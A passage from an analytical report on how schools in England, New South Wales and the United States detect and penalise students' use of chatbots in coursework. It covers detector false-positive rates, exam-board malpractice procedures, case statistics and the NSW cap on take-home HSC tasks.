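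Evidence on disabled students is thinner still. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to spot the output of GPT-2. They ran it on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but small, at about four or five extra flags per thousand posts. The researchers inferred who was autistic from where people posted. Nobody appears to have run the current commercial detectors on the work of autistic or dyslexic students.

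An error rate measured in one test can also be a poor guide to results in another. That old OpenAI detector flagged fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts, but OpenAI detectors of the same family flagged 93% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts and 95% of Jabarian and Imas's human passages.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the leading detectors on essays that school pupils are known to have written unaided. The closest tests used university work. HEPI mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments in which the detector gave every one an AI score of zero. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) tested 13 detectors on university students' assignments, theses and code and reported much worse results, with 88% of AI-generated content escaping detection after a mixture of edits.

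Pupils' answers are often short, and detectors do worst on short texts. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. Few teachers would check a text that short, but a one-paragraph homework answer isn't much longer.

### Whether a second detector helps

A teacher who doubts a flag may try another detector. Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram, compared it with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI. Russell and colleagues found that the two agreed on 88.2% of the articles. Two detectors that guessed at random would agree on half of them, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

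kappa = (0.882 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.764

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPTZero gave the same result as Pangram for 98.4% of the articles Pangram had classified as human but only 78.4% of those it had classified as AI, probably because the two products treat mixed text differently.

Detectors agree least on the kind of text that teachers are most likely to be unsure about. On Karr and colleagues' abstracts, which included many AI rewrites of human text, kappa between detectors was only 0.50 for the older set and 0.54 for the recent one, and it fell to about 0.2 after the humanizer was used.

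Agreement between detectors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the 2023 TOEFL test, all seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays. If they had erred independently, each with a 61.3% chance of flagging an essay, all seven would have flagged only about three. An essay whose plain style misleads one detector is likely to mislead another, so a second flag adds less evidence against the student than an independent one would.

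### What the rates mean for a school

Suppose a school runs a detector on 1,000 essays, of which a chatbot wrote 200. The detector catches 85% of AI essays and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 170 of the 200 AI essays and 8 of the 800 that students wrote themselves. Of the 178 flags, 95.5% are correct.

The same detector looks much worse if either the students or their habits change:

| Situation (1,000 essays) | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
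|---|---|---|---|
| 200 AI essays, 85% caught | 170 | 8 | 4% |
| 200 AI essays, all humanized, 4% caught | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 20 AI essays, 85% caught | 17 | 10 | 37% |
| 200 AI essays, 85% caught, false positive rate 0.1% | 170 | 1 | under 1% |

If every student who cheats uses a humanizer that cuts detection to 4%, a flag is as likely to be wrong as right. If only half of them do, the detector catches 89 AI essays, and the 8 false flags make up 8% of all flags. Humanizers don't change an honest student's risk of being flagged, but they make each flag less reliable because the detector catches fewer AI essays.

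Cheating is rare in the third row's class, perhaps because the teacher knows the students well or has them write mostly in class. More than a third of the flags there are false, although the software is the same. Emi and Spero made this point about a competitor, Originality.ai, in 2024. They measured its false positive rate at 9.24% and noted that most of its flags would then fall on human documents, because human writing is far more common. That holds if AI wrote fewer than about one document in 12.

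None of the rows includes students who polish their own work with AI. If 200 of the 800 honest students did so with permission, and the detector flagged 64% of their essays, as Pangram did with the older rewritten abstracts, the school would have another 128 flags, more than 15 times the number of false positives on untouched essays.

A student's chance of being falsely flagged grows with each essay they submit. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate, a student who submits 20 essays has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of being falsely flagged at least once. At a 0.1% rate, the chance is about 2%.

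This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and they may not be, because a student's style stays roughly the same from one essay to the next. If the detector's mistakes fall on the same few people, most students will never be falsely flagged and a few will be flagged several times. As a rough check, Pangram labeled 2.8% of the admissions essays from 2022 as AI or mixed, so independent errors would have affected about 13% of applicants with five essays each. The actual figure was 11.9%, and the figures for 2020 and 2021 were also slightly below what independence predicts. Errors therefore seem to cluster only a little, at least for adults writing on similar topics, and the 18% is a reasonable estimate.

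### Makers and critics

Companies that sell detectors advertise error rates that few human judges could match. Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text with almost no false positives, and GPTZero claims an average accuracy of 99.76% and a false positive rate of 0.08%, according to marketing claims compiled by Karr and colleagues. Independent tests largely support the companies' figures for human writing with no AI involvement. Pangram's in particular have held up in tests by several research teams on thousands of texts.

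The high detection rates hold for essays that come straight from a chatbot after a simple request, but not for text that AI has polished, imitated or humanized. A teacher wouldn't learn this from the companies' headline figures. Pangram and GPTZero now offer labels for AI-assisted writing. This is a sensible response, but most of the false positives on the admissions essays came from the mixed label.

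Turnitin, which many schools already have for plagiarism, is harder to judge because Jabarian and Imas, Karr and colleagues and Epoch AI all left it out. Its claim of a false positive rate below 1% rests mainly on the company's own tests. Josh Johnston, who runs its work on AI, said in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that a detection should be "a kick-off to a conversation" between teacher and student. This is a more modest claim than a reader might infer from a percentage score, and the arithmetic supports it.

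*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) argues that better engineering can't stop detectors from wrongly flagging students' work. A marker usually doesn't know how an individual student writes, so the detector has to apply one standard to everyone. Any useful detector must therefore wrongly flag some students' work, at a rate that depends on how much student writing overlaps with AI writing.

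The total variation limit from the last section shows how this could happen to one person. If a student's natural style is at a total variation distance of 0.5 from a chatbot's, a detector that catches 95% of that chatbot's essays must flag at least 45% of the student's own, even if its average false positive rate across the school is 0.1%.

Garland's argument proves that such students would suffer if they exist, but not how many there are. The near-zero rates on old essays suggest that they are rare among experienced adult writers. They could be more common among teenagers who have learned to write essays to a formula, but only a test on pupils' work would show whether they are.

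*Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) argues that education should not use detectors at all, partly because nobody can test them in real conditions, where the true origin of a text is unknown. This is a fair objection to estimates of detection rates, since Isley and colleagues couldn't estimate how many AI essays GPTZero missed without knowing which applicants had used AI. But it mostly doesn't apply to false positives, which can be measured well enough by running detectors on essays written before language models were widely available.

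Old essays have a weakness that will grow with time. Today's students read a lot of chatbot prose, and some may have started to write like it even when they work without a chatbot. Karr and colleagues list as an open question whether prose that recent models have influenced gets higher detector scores even when a person wrote it. Essays from before 2022 can't answer that, so researchers would need new ones from students who wrote under supervision.

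## From a teacher's suspicion to a penalty

Whatever a detector's score, someone has to decide whether the student broke the rules. In England, an exam board decides once the student has formally declared the work her own. In New South Wales the school decides, and in the United States a single teacher often makes the first decision.

### One essay through the English procedure

Suppose our history student's essay counts towards her A-level, and she used a chatbot to write a good part of it without saying so. Her teacher marks it before the exam board sees it, so the teacher is usually the first to have doubts.

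JCQ advises teachers to compare a suspect essay with the student's work done in class or under supervision, looking at spelling, grammar, vocabulary, tone and general understanding. A typed essay from a student who normally writes by hand is another sign of AI use. Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, says in Schools Week's *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026) that an essay much longer than the teacher expected is also a sign.

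JCQ also lists clues that need no comparison, such as American spelling, references that nobody can find, several conclusions in one essay, and a chatbot's disclaimer left in the text. These mostly catch careless students. JCQ acknowledges that a user can ask a chatbot to write at a different level.

Comparing coursework with a student's other writing gives better evidence because it is based on what that student can do. But students have weeks to read, draft and revise coursework, so it should be better than what they write in a lesson. A teacher who treats improvement as suspicious will sometimes suspect a student who worked hard. Comparison is harder with private candidates, whom the school enters for the exam but hasn't taught. JCQ suggests having them do some of the work under supervision.

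The teacher should then talk to the student. Ofqual's *SLT briefing pack* (2026) advises asking her to explain her thinking and describe how she worked. In the six cases that JCQ has published, six of the eight students admitted using AI, one declined to comment and one denied it. JCQ picked the cases to illustrate different situations, so the proportion who admitted it may not be typical.

The next step depends on whether she has signed the declaration of authenticity, the form on which a candidate confirms the work is her own. If she hasn't, the school deals with the matter under its own malpractice policy and doesn't have to tell the exam board. The school should not normally give her credit for anything that isn't her work. She can appeal, but only within the school.

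If a student has signed the declaration that the work is her own, JCQ's *Suspected Malpractice Policies and Procedures* (2025) requires the head to report the case to the exam board. Failing to report it is itself malpractice, and a school that withdraws her from the qualification to avoid the problem also comes under suspicion. Schools therefore have good reason to check work carefully before students sign, and to settle doubtful cases early and informally. In Schools Week, Bauckham describes deciding when to refer work as an ethical burden on teachers.

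The board decides who gathers the evidence, and usually chooses the head or a senior colleague who doesn't manage the history department. That person must tell the student what she is accused of, show her the evidence, explain the possible penalties and give her time to respond in writing. An adult can sit with her during interviews but can't answer for her. The report to the board must include anything in her favour.

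When nobody disputes the facts, one official at the exam board can decide the case. Otherwise it goes to the board's malpractice committee, which may be a panel or a named member of staff, but can't include anyone who gathered the evidence. Neither the student nor her headteacher can attend. The committee may consider only evidence the student has seen, and she can send it a final written statement.

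### How sure the board has to be

The committee uses the balance of probabilities, which means that malpractice must be more likely than not. In the last section's example of a school where cheating is rare, a detector's flag had only a 63% chance of being right, but that alone would meet the standard.

Other evidence can raise that 63% considerably, but only if it is independent of the score. A change of style is useful evidence if the teacher noticed it before running the detector, but it adds very little if the style only began to seem odd after the teacher saw the flag.

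If the evidence is inconclusive, JCQ also allows the board to protect the qualification by refusing a student's work or withholding her result, without finding her guilty. The board may instead give her an estimated grade for the affected part.

### Penalties and appeals

JCQ publishes a scale of usual penalties for plagiarism, which includes copying from AI tools without acknowledgement. Boards can depart from it.

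| What the board finds | Usual penalty |
|---|---|
| A minor amount of plagiarism, or poor referencing in places | Warning |
| Plagiarism from a source the student listed, or a minor amount from one she did not list | Loss of marks |
| Plagiarism from an unlisted source, or from a listed source that supplied the substance of the work | Loss of the unit or the whole qualification, or a ban on entering exams |

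For example, a teacher noticed that parts of two A-level history students' coursework didn't match the rest or the students' usual writing, and the school then ran a detector. The detector rated the first student's essay as highly likely to be AI-generated. The student said that ChatGPT had written only a guideline, which they had handed in by mistake. The exam board, AQA, disqualified this student from the whole A-level. The second student admitted using ChatGPT to improve the essay and add new material, and lost all the marks for the coursework component.

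A qualification's pass rules can make a mild penalty severe. A criminology student who had rushed the notes allowed in a supervised assessment copied out a section of them that an AI tool had written. The exam board WJEC removed the marks for that section only, but the course requires a minimum mark on every criterion, so the student did not get the qualification.

When choosing a penalty, the committee considers the mildest first. It usually gives little weight to the consequences for the student, such as a lost university place. The student can normally retake the work at the next opportunity unless the board has also barred her.

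Our history student can't appeal against the penalty herself unless she is a private candidate. Her head has to do it for her, normally within 14 days. The school reported her, so a head who believes the accusation has little reason to contest it. If the appeal fails, the school has 21 days to ask Ofqual to review the case, according to Ofqual's *Background info for qualification appeals 2024 to 2025 academic year*. The target for an appeal hearing was ten weeks, not counting the preliminary stage, so a student who learns of her penalty in the summer could miss the start of university even if she wins.

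### Where the school decides

Schools in New South Wales themselves investigate suspected malpractice in the school-based half of the HSC, set the penalty and hear any appeal. Each school names its decision-makers, who might be the principal or a small team, and must tell students in writing how the procedure works and what the penalties are.

The burden of proof also differs between New South Wales and England. In New South Wales, a suspected student must provide evidence that all unacknowledged work is her own, according to the Department of Education's *Preventing and managing malpractice in Stage 6 school-based assessment*. She can show drafts, notes and working plans, or answer questions about the task. In England, the exam board must be satisfied that she probably cheated, though in practice it will ask her for much the same material. An honest student who wrote her essay in one sitting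 and kept no notes is therefore in a weaker position in New South Wales than in England.

The Sydney system can settle a case in days, and the people who decide know the student. But two students who did the same thing can get different penalties at different schools, and no outside body hears appeals. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a notice to schools, NESA asks them to make sure students can be confident that plagiarism controls will be applied fairly, but leaves the method to them.

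Schools must record each offence in NESA's malpractice register, with the student's identifier, the course, the date, the type of task, the type of offence and the penalty. NESA uses the register to collect data, and the school's decision does not need NESA's approval.

Schools in the United States usually have no exam board to report to. A teacher who decides that a chatbot wrote an essay can give it a zero, and the school may add a detention or a disciplinary record. An appeal typically goes to the principal and then to the district, and a family that still disagrees has to go to court. The student's protection depends heavily on local policy.

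### What a detector score counts for

British authorities allow detectors but tell schools and exam boards not to decide a case on a detector's score alone. JCQ calls detectors a useful part of the evidence. *Guidance for teachers preventing AI misuse in assessments*, from the exam board Eduqas, lists them among the things to consider but tells teachers not to rely on them entirely. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises exam boards to use detection tools as evidence but never as the sole basis for a decision, and to take account of false positives and false negatives.

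JCQ's account of detectors is out of date because it still describes them all as measuring how predictable the words are. JCQ also suggests that a second detector may help when a teacher suspects misuse, though different detectors often make the same mistakes.

The New South Wales education department calls AI detection tools unreliable and does not recommend them. That is a fair description of many free detectors but too broad for the best commercial ones, which rarely flag human writing that has not been edited with AI.

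American districts can mostly decide for themselves whether to use AI detectors, and they disagree. NPR reported in December 2025 that Broward County, a large Florida district, was paying more than $550,000 for a three-year Turnitin contract. The same report said that Prince George's County in Maryland advised teachers not to rely on detectors, but a teacher there had used one anyway. Teachers in a district that discourages detectors can still find a free one online, which may well be worse than the product the district declined to buy.

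In one of the published British cases, an examiner marking a typed GCSE religious studies paper noticed American spellings and ideas too sophisticated for the level. AQA ran the script through a detector, which gave a high probability of AI use. The student denied using AI, but AQA found that they had and removed all the marks for that paper.

The school later reported that the student's marks were out of line with earlier results, and an investigation found that nobody had turned off internet access on the student's word processor. AQA then ran the rest of the student's scripts through the detector and removed marks from several more papers. The student could have used AI, and the pattern is consistent with that, but AQA seems to have relied mainly on the detector when it penalised those extra papers.

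### How well teachers recognise AI writing

Authorities that distrust detectors rely more on the judgement of teachers and examiners. In the best-known test of that judgement, at the University of Reading in 2023, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted 33 sets of answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to online exams in five psychology modules under invented student names (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to question 94% of the submissions and gave the AI answers marks that averaged about half a degree class higher than those of real students.

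The Reading markers were not looking for AI, and they had no earlier work to compare because the students were fictitious. A teacher of 25 A-level students can look for AI and compare an essay with the student's earlier work. Still, warning teachers to look for AI isn't enough. In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Johanna Fleckenstein and colleagues asked trainee and experienced teachers to tell pupils' essays from ChatGPT's. Neither group could do it reliably, and both were overconfident.

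Familiarity with chatbots seems to help much more. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer gave 300 articles, half of them written by AI, to people who often use language models for writing. The majority vote of the five best judges was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI texts had been paraphrased or run through a humanizer. People who rarely used chatbots did little better than guessing. Published articles are easier to judge than school essays in some ways, and few schools can assign five experts to each suspicious piece of homework. But a department could reasonably ask the member who uses AI most for a second opinion.

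None of these tests measured the method JCQ gives most weight, in which a teacher compares an essay with the same student's supervised work. This is probably more accurate than judging a stranger's essay, but nobody knows by how much, or how often it leads teachers to suspect honest students.

### When students contest the finding

The most closely watched American case began in late 2023 at Hingham High School in Massachusetts, where a student and a classmate were writing a script for a history documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Turnitin flagged the text as AI-generated. The teacher checked the document's revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes on it, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The script also cited books that did not exist. The student had used the AI tool in Grammarly, a writing program. The school failed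 him on parts of the project and gave him a Saturday detention.

His parents sued, arguing that the school handbook did not forbid AI. In November 2024 a federal judge refused to order the school to change his grade while the case continued. The judge found that the school had reasonable grounds to conclude he had cheated, and that pasting in generated text without acknowledgement broke the ordinary rules on honest work. This was a preliminary ruling on whether the family was likely to win. The case is also weak evidence about detectors, because the revision history, the invented books and the student's own account would have supported the school without Turnitin's flag.

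German courts have also sided with institutions in two interim decisions. In November 2023 the administrative court in Munich ruled against an applicant whom the Technical University of Munich had rejected for a master's programme because it believed that AI had written much of his essay. The court relied on software and on the judgement of experienced academics, who had compared the essay with what applicants normally write. In December 2025 the administrative court in Hamburg rejected an urgent application from a ninth-grade pupil who had used ChatGPT for an English assignment. The court treated this as deception even though the teacher had not expressly banned chatbots.

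Findings of misconduct are less likely to be upheld when they rest on one kind of evidence. The OIA, which handles students' complaints against universities in England and Wales, describes in its *Case Summaries* a university that found a student guilty on the basis of an oral examination alone. The examiners asked about the subject but did not let the student explain how they had produced the assignment, and the university did not properly consider the student's point about using Grammarly. The OIA recommended that the university offer to consider the accusation again. In another case the OIA rejected the student's complaint because the university had weighed the student's answers in an oral examination, their draft notes and their responses to the allegation. The university had also checked that the student knew its AI policy.

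False accusations against school pupils are hard to document because an innocent student can seldom prove that she didn't use AI. The best evidence comes from essays whose origin is known. In 2023 a Washington Post columnist tested Turnitin's new detector on samples he had made with high school students, and it flagged part of an essay that a Californian student had written herself.

The Maryland teacher's case is closer to what worries parents. According to NPR, a 17-year-old lost marks on a piece about the music she listens to after a detector put the probability of AI at about 31%. Even if that score was accurate, she had probably written the piece herself. She denied using AI, and her mother had to take it up with the school. England's procedure would not prevent a teacher from making the same mistake, but once a student has signed the declaration, an exam board would have to look at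 the evidence before the student lost any marks.

### What the case counts measure

The number of recorded cases depends on how many students misuse AI and on how many of those the school catches and penalises. It also includes honest students whom the school wrongly finds guilty:

recorded cases = (misuse × share caught and penalised) + (honest work × share wrongly penalised)

The number of penalties can rise even if students misuse AI no more than before. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 essays, students misuse AI in 1,000. Schools catch and penalise 5% of these, or 50 essays, and wrongly penalise 0.1% of the 9,000 honest essays, or nine, for a total of 59. If teachers get better at spotting AI the next year and schools catch 10%, the total rises to 109, an 85% increase.

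An authority that watches only the count can also miss a rise in misuse. If misuse doubles to 2,000 essays but better humanizers cut the share that schools catch to 2.5%, the count is still 58.

In its March 2026 advice to school leaders on AI in coursework, the *SLT briefing pack*, Ofqual warned that penalties in England in 2025 included 1,125 cases in which students lost a whole GCSE or A-level. That figure covers every kind of student malpractice in that summer's exams, not only AI use, according to Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025).

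| Proven student cases in England | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All malpractice | 5,155 | 5,025 |
| Phones and other communication devices | 2,140 | 2,225 |
| Plagiarism involving AI | 85 | 100 |
| Other plagiarism (approximate) | 70 | 35 |

About 125 cases in 2025 involved plagiarism and no other offence, and about 20% of these led to the most serious category of penalty. These roughly 25 cases, with or without AI, are a small part of the 1,125 in that category. Phone offences alone account for about 510. The category includes losing a single unit or component and being barred from future exams, as well as losing a qualification, according to Ofqual's *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025).

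Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) reports Bauckham's warning that students could lose an entire GCSE or A-level for undisclosed AI use. This happened to one of the history students, but it is less common than the briefing implies. Of the cases that involved only plagiarism, 36% ended in a warning and 42% in a loss of marks.

The 100 AI cases are almost certainly far fewer than the number of students who misused AI. They amount to about one for every 14,000 students who took these qualifications, though many of those students had no coursework to write. The count excludes students whose teachers caught them before they signed the declaration, as well as investigations still open on 12 November 2025. Some AI cheating in exams may also be counted in other categories, since using a chatbot on a phone is a phone offence.

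The rise from 85 to 100 is small, and Ofqual rounds these figures to the nearest five. Other plagiarism fell, possibly because students switched from copying websites to asking chatbots. That switch would increase AI's share of cases even if total plagiarism barely changed or fell. Exam boards may also have become quicker to classify a case as AI, because they began reporting AI and other plagiarism separately only in 2024.

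Ofqual doesn't treat the low count as reassuring. In its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent to exam boards in November, it acknowledges that it is increasingly hard to tell reliably whether unsupervised extended writing is entirely the student's own. If examiners can't tell, most misuse will go unrecorded.

New South Wales has a larger count, but it is even less useful for measuring AI misuse. The number of students in its register reportedly rose from 595 in 2019 to 1,149 in later figures. OECD's *AI-Driven Cheating Prompts Overhaul of NSW School Assessments*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, attributes more than 1,000 cases to AI misuse. The register can't support that claim, because it sorts offences into misrepresentation, plagiarism and collusion, and schools don't have to record whether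 the student used AI.

AI probably explains a good part of the increase, since 2019 was three years before ChatGPT. But schools may also have become more alert, or more diligent about filling in the register, and the total doesn't show how much each cause contributed. NESA could find out fairly easily by adding one field to the form.

The two sets of figures also don't show where students cheat more, because they count different cases. A New South Wales school has to log offences in all school-based HSC tasks. An English school has to report coursework cases only if the student has already signed a declaration that the work is their own, and many English qualifications have no coursework. A student caught cheating in a first draft could therefore appear in the Australian figures but not in the English ones.

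## Moving written work under supervision

When teachers can't tell who wrote a take-home essay, an authority can have students write it under supervision instead. Nobody then has to judge whether a chatbot wrote the text, which spares honest students the risk of a false accusation. But this takes up lesson time, and some kinds of work are hard to do under supervision.

### The New South Wales cap

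NESA now allows schools one take-home task in each HSC course, worth at most 15% of the school-based mark. That mark makes up half of the HSC result, so the task can count for no more than 7.5% of the total.

The state's education minister, Prue Car, asked NESA in August 2026 for a complete moratorium on unsupervised take-home tasks, and Information Age describes the cap as a compromise. The government announced the cap on 1 September. NESA changed its formal rules on 16 September and published answers to common questions on 24 September. The new term began on 13 October, so schools had less than four weeks after the rule change to rewrite their assessment plans.

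Year 12 in New South Wales starts in the last term of the previous calendar year, which is why the cap reaches students in stages:

| Students taking the HSC in | Year 11 tasks | Year 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | No cap | No cap |
| 2027 | No cap | Cap from October 2026 |
| 2028 | Cap from early 2027 | Cap |

NESA's board will also consider extra advice for particular subjects from 2028.

Major works are exempt from the cap, and so are some courses whose tasks build up to one, including creative arts, technologies and English Extension 2. Schools must still authenticate this work, according to IndyNR's *Take home HSC assessments slashed in bid to curb AI use*. The exemption makes sense for a painting or a piece of furniture, since a teacher can watch it take shape. It is harder to defend for English Extension 2, where the major work is usually a long piece of writing and so among the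 work most exposed to chatbots.

Schools can decide what replaces the take-home tasks because they still choose the number, type and weighting of in-school tasks, as Catholic Schools NSW told its schools in *Scholaris newsletter 1/9/2026* (2026). They can use oral tasks or process diaries, in which students record how a piece of work developed, or they could simply set more exams.

NESA's *New Stage 6 school-based assessment requirements* previously limited schools to one written task per course that imitated the HSC exam, worth at most 30% of the Year 12 school mark. NESA's *Change to the HSC school-based assessment ACE rule* then gave schools flexibility over the number, type and weighting of tasks from 2025. NESA now limits work done at home, but still lets schools decide how much to use exam-style tasks.

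### How the exam adjusts school marks

A student who cheats on a take-home task in New South Wales gains less than the task's weight suggests, and most of the gain comes at the expense of classmates. This is because NESA adjusts each school's marks in each course to fit how that school's students did in the HSC exam, since some schools mark more generously than others.

Broadly, the top school mark becomes the group's highest exam mark, the average school mark becomes the group's average exam mark, and the lowest school mark moves to about the group's lowest exam mark. NESA then fits a smooth curve to convert the marks in between. Students stay in the order their school ranked them.

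Suppose five students take history at one school and score 88, 80, 74, 66 and 52 in the exam, an average of 72. Their teacher has given them school marks of 92, 84, 76, 68 and 60. The curve that meets all three conditions is:

adjusted mark = 74 + 9u − u², where u = (school mark − 76) / 8

The student with a school mark of 84, for example, has u = 1 and gets 74 + 9 − 1 = 82.

Suppose Dan, who is fourth, has a chatbot do his take-home work and scores 32 points higher on it. If take-home tasks make up half of the school mark, his school mark rises by 16, from 68 to 84. If they make up 15%, it rises by 4.8, to 72.8. Everyone's exam marks stay the same.

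| Student | Honest school mark | Adjusted, nobody cheats | Adjusted, Dan cheats, tasks worth 50% | Adjusted, Dan cheats, task worth 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 92 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Ben | 84 | 82 | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| Chloe | 76 | 74 | 66.8 | 71.7 |
| Dan | 68 | 64 | 76.6 | 68.0 |
| Ed | 60 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

Without the cap, Dan gains 12.6 points on his adjusted mark, and Ben and Chloe lose 12.6 between them. With the cap, he gains 4. The exam counts for the other half of the HSC result, so the cap cuts his overall gain from about 6 points to 2. In a larger class, each classmate would lose less.

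If all five students used a chatbot and gained equally from it, their adjusted marks would not change. A school therefore can't improve its results by tolerating misuse. Its students could even do worse, because those who learn less and do badly in the exam lower the group's average, which also lowers the honest students' school marks.

A few students can still gain a lot by cheating. A student who reaches the top of the school's ranking by cheating receives the group's highest exam mark as the school-based half of their result, even if someone else scored it. A student who is ill at exam time may be graded entirely on school marks.

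NESA's *Development of HSC school-based assessment programs* tells schools to give each student feedback on their position within the group. A student who knows that only a few marks separate her from the next place may be more tempted to cheat. Schools don't have to keep the assignments themselves, so there may be little to examine if a classmate complains months later.

In England, moderators check a sample of each school's coursework to see whether teachers marked it to the right standard, but they do not scale the marks to fit exam results. If nobody notices that a chatbot wrote an essay, the mark therefore counts in full toward the student's total.

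### Teachers' worries and the objections

In May 2026 Learning First, an Australian education consultancy, published a report on AI in schools, warning that many senior secondary assessments were open to AI plagiarism. Information Age reports that around 80% of the teachers and school leaders surveyed worried about AI's effect on education, and half of the secondary teachers did not know how to stop students using it to cheat. Quarry's *Nation-leading AI rule change for students a step in the right direction* gives the sample as nearly 3,400 teachers in New South Wales.

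A survey of worried teachers supports the main reason for a cap, that teachers could not police take-home tasks themselves. Car told reporters that teachers found it very difficult to tell whether students had used AI on these tasks. The survey can't show how much misuse there was or whether 15% is the right limit.

Paul Martin, NESA's chief executive, gave a second reason, calling AI a short-cut that "bypasses the opportunity to build knowledge and learning". The cap should help somewhat, since students who must write in class have a reason to learn the material first. But it does not apply to ungraded homework, where much of the practice happens.

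Few people seem to have objected in public. Matt Bower, who leads a research group on AI in schools at Macquarie University, told Quarry that the state needed to take this step, but he also wants schools to assess how well students use AI. In English, for example, students could write a poem themselves and set it to AI-generated music, while in music they could use AI more freely for the words. He thinks schools can keep take-home tasks if teachers mark the process and link the work to a live performance.

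christiemcm (2026), in *Embrace the Process*, a post on the website of the Australian education group ADSEI, makes a broader criticism. The post argues that the need for a cap exposes a systemic problem, namely how willing students are to hand over their work. If students care only about the mark, supervision will stop them from cheating in that task but won't make them want to learn. This is a fair point, but it is not much of an argument against the cap. Schools will take years to change how students feel about marks, and NESA has to award certificates in the meantime.

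### England reconsiders its remaining coursework

The Conservatives removed most coursework in England before ChatGPT existed, according to *Scrapping essays over AI fears ‘never off the table’, says Ofqual boss* (Booth, 2026). Ofqual's main concern is the unsupervised extended writing that makes up 20% of A-level history and English.

Ofqual's position hardened quickly. At an earlier event Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, was still considering whether "any action is needed", according to FE Week. He also commissioned internal work on how far students were already misusing AI in coursework and how reforming the qualifications could help (Schools Week's *Ofqual boss signals anxiety to DfE about AI in A level coursework*). In March 2026 he wrote to the exam boards about malpractice and set out what he expected them to do about phones in exam halls and AI in coursework.

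By April Bauckham was "evaluating" the boards' replies. He told Booth that getting rid of coursework could "never be off the table" and might be right in some cases. He also described two ways of keeping it. Teachers could review the work with students at more checkpoints and sign it off as authentic each time, or students could be required to give more footnotes and source references. He called the boards' proposals interesting, but all four refused to show their letters to journalists.

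Footnotes would catch a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer without checking it, but current chatbots can search the web and cite real sources. Checkpoints are more promising because the teacher sees the work develop, although a student can still ask a chatbot for the next stage at home.

In July Bauckham said that plans for written coursework in England's forthcoming qualifications would face "far, far more scrutiny", according to *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026). He cited University College London's law school, which had moved towards in-person assessment. The first of the new qualifications will be V Levels, vocational courses for students over 16, with three subjects due in 2027. In its *Letter from the Secretary of State for Education*, the Department for Education says it expects V Levels to include practical tasks marked by teachers,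 and raises generative AI as a risk to the authenticity of students' work.

On 18 November 2026 Bauckham told the boards that Ofqual would "soon" propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three English A-levels. He did not say what the changes would be. He said Ofqual would also consider other subjects where it could no longer be confident that the work was authentic, and he invited the boards to send him ideas before any formal consultation. As of early December, Ofqual does not appear to have opened one.

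If Ofqual moves the 20% into exams, students will spend more time in them, while the government wants less exam time at GCSE. On 30 November the education secretary, Lucy Powell, set out priorities for GCSE reform that include shorter exams and better assessment of practical skills (Department for Education, *Letter to Ofqual*, 2026). Her letter does not cover A-levels, so there is no direct conflict, but a government that has promised to cut GCSE exam time by about 10% may not want to defend longer exams for 18-year-olds.

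Bauckham is unsure about digital art, but he worries less about art made with paint and pens because students make it in front of their teachers. The same reasoning suggests a compromise for history and English, in which students would research at home and write at school.

### Writing in school after research at home

Northern Ireland already does this for GCSE English. CCEA, the agency that runs curriculum and assessment there, sets 20% of English Literature and 40% of English Language as internal assessment, half of the latter being speaking and listening. Mackinnon describes the controls on the written tasks:

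- CCEA sets the themes and changes them every year, and teachers can adapt the tasks for their students.
- Students plan and research over time, partly at home, and the teacher can give feedback at this stage.
- They then write the final version under supervision, over more than one session if necessary, with a clean copy of the text and no notes, dictionary or internet.
- The school locks the work away between sessions, and outside moderators check the marking.

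The course specification dates from 2017, so these controls were not a response to AI, but they suit the problem well. A student can still ask a chatbot for a thesis and a plan, but she can't bring them into the room on paper. She has to remember the argument well enough to write it out, and she probably learns something by doing so. She could memorise a whole chatbot essay, but that would be a lot of work for a small part of her grade.

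Northern Ireland does not supervise all written work this way. Its A-level English Literature course still includes a 2,500-word essay, worth 20%, that students write over a longer period and with much more freedom. The government has proposed exam-focused GCSEs, which could end the supervised arrangement. It has also proposed a different balance of assessment at A-level, which might increase coursework.

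The ban on notes matters because students can otherwise copy out AI-generated text under supervision, as a criminology student did in the British case from the last section. Norway's exams had the same weakness. Only a sample of students, often around 20%, sits a given exam at the end of upper secondary school, except for the written exam in Norwegian, which is compulsory. Selected students find out only 48 hours beforehand, and they used to spend that time preparing notes to take in.

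Because a chatbot can produce a model answer to every likely question in ten minutes, Norway consulted on the rules in 2023–24 and ended the use of prepared notes from spring 2025. Students can still use extracts from sources, but the school has to provide clean copies.

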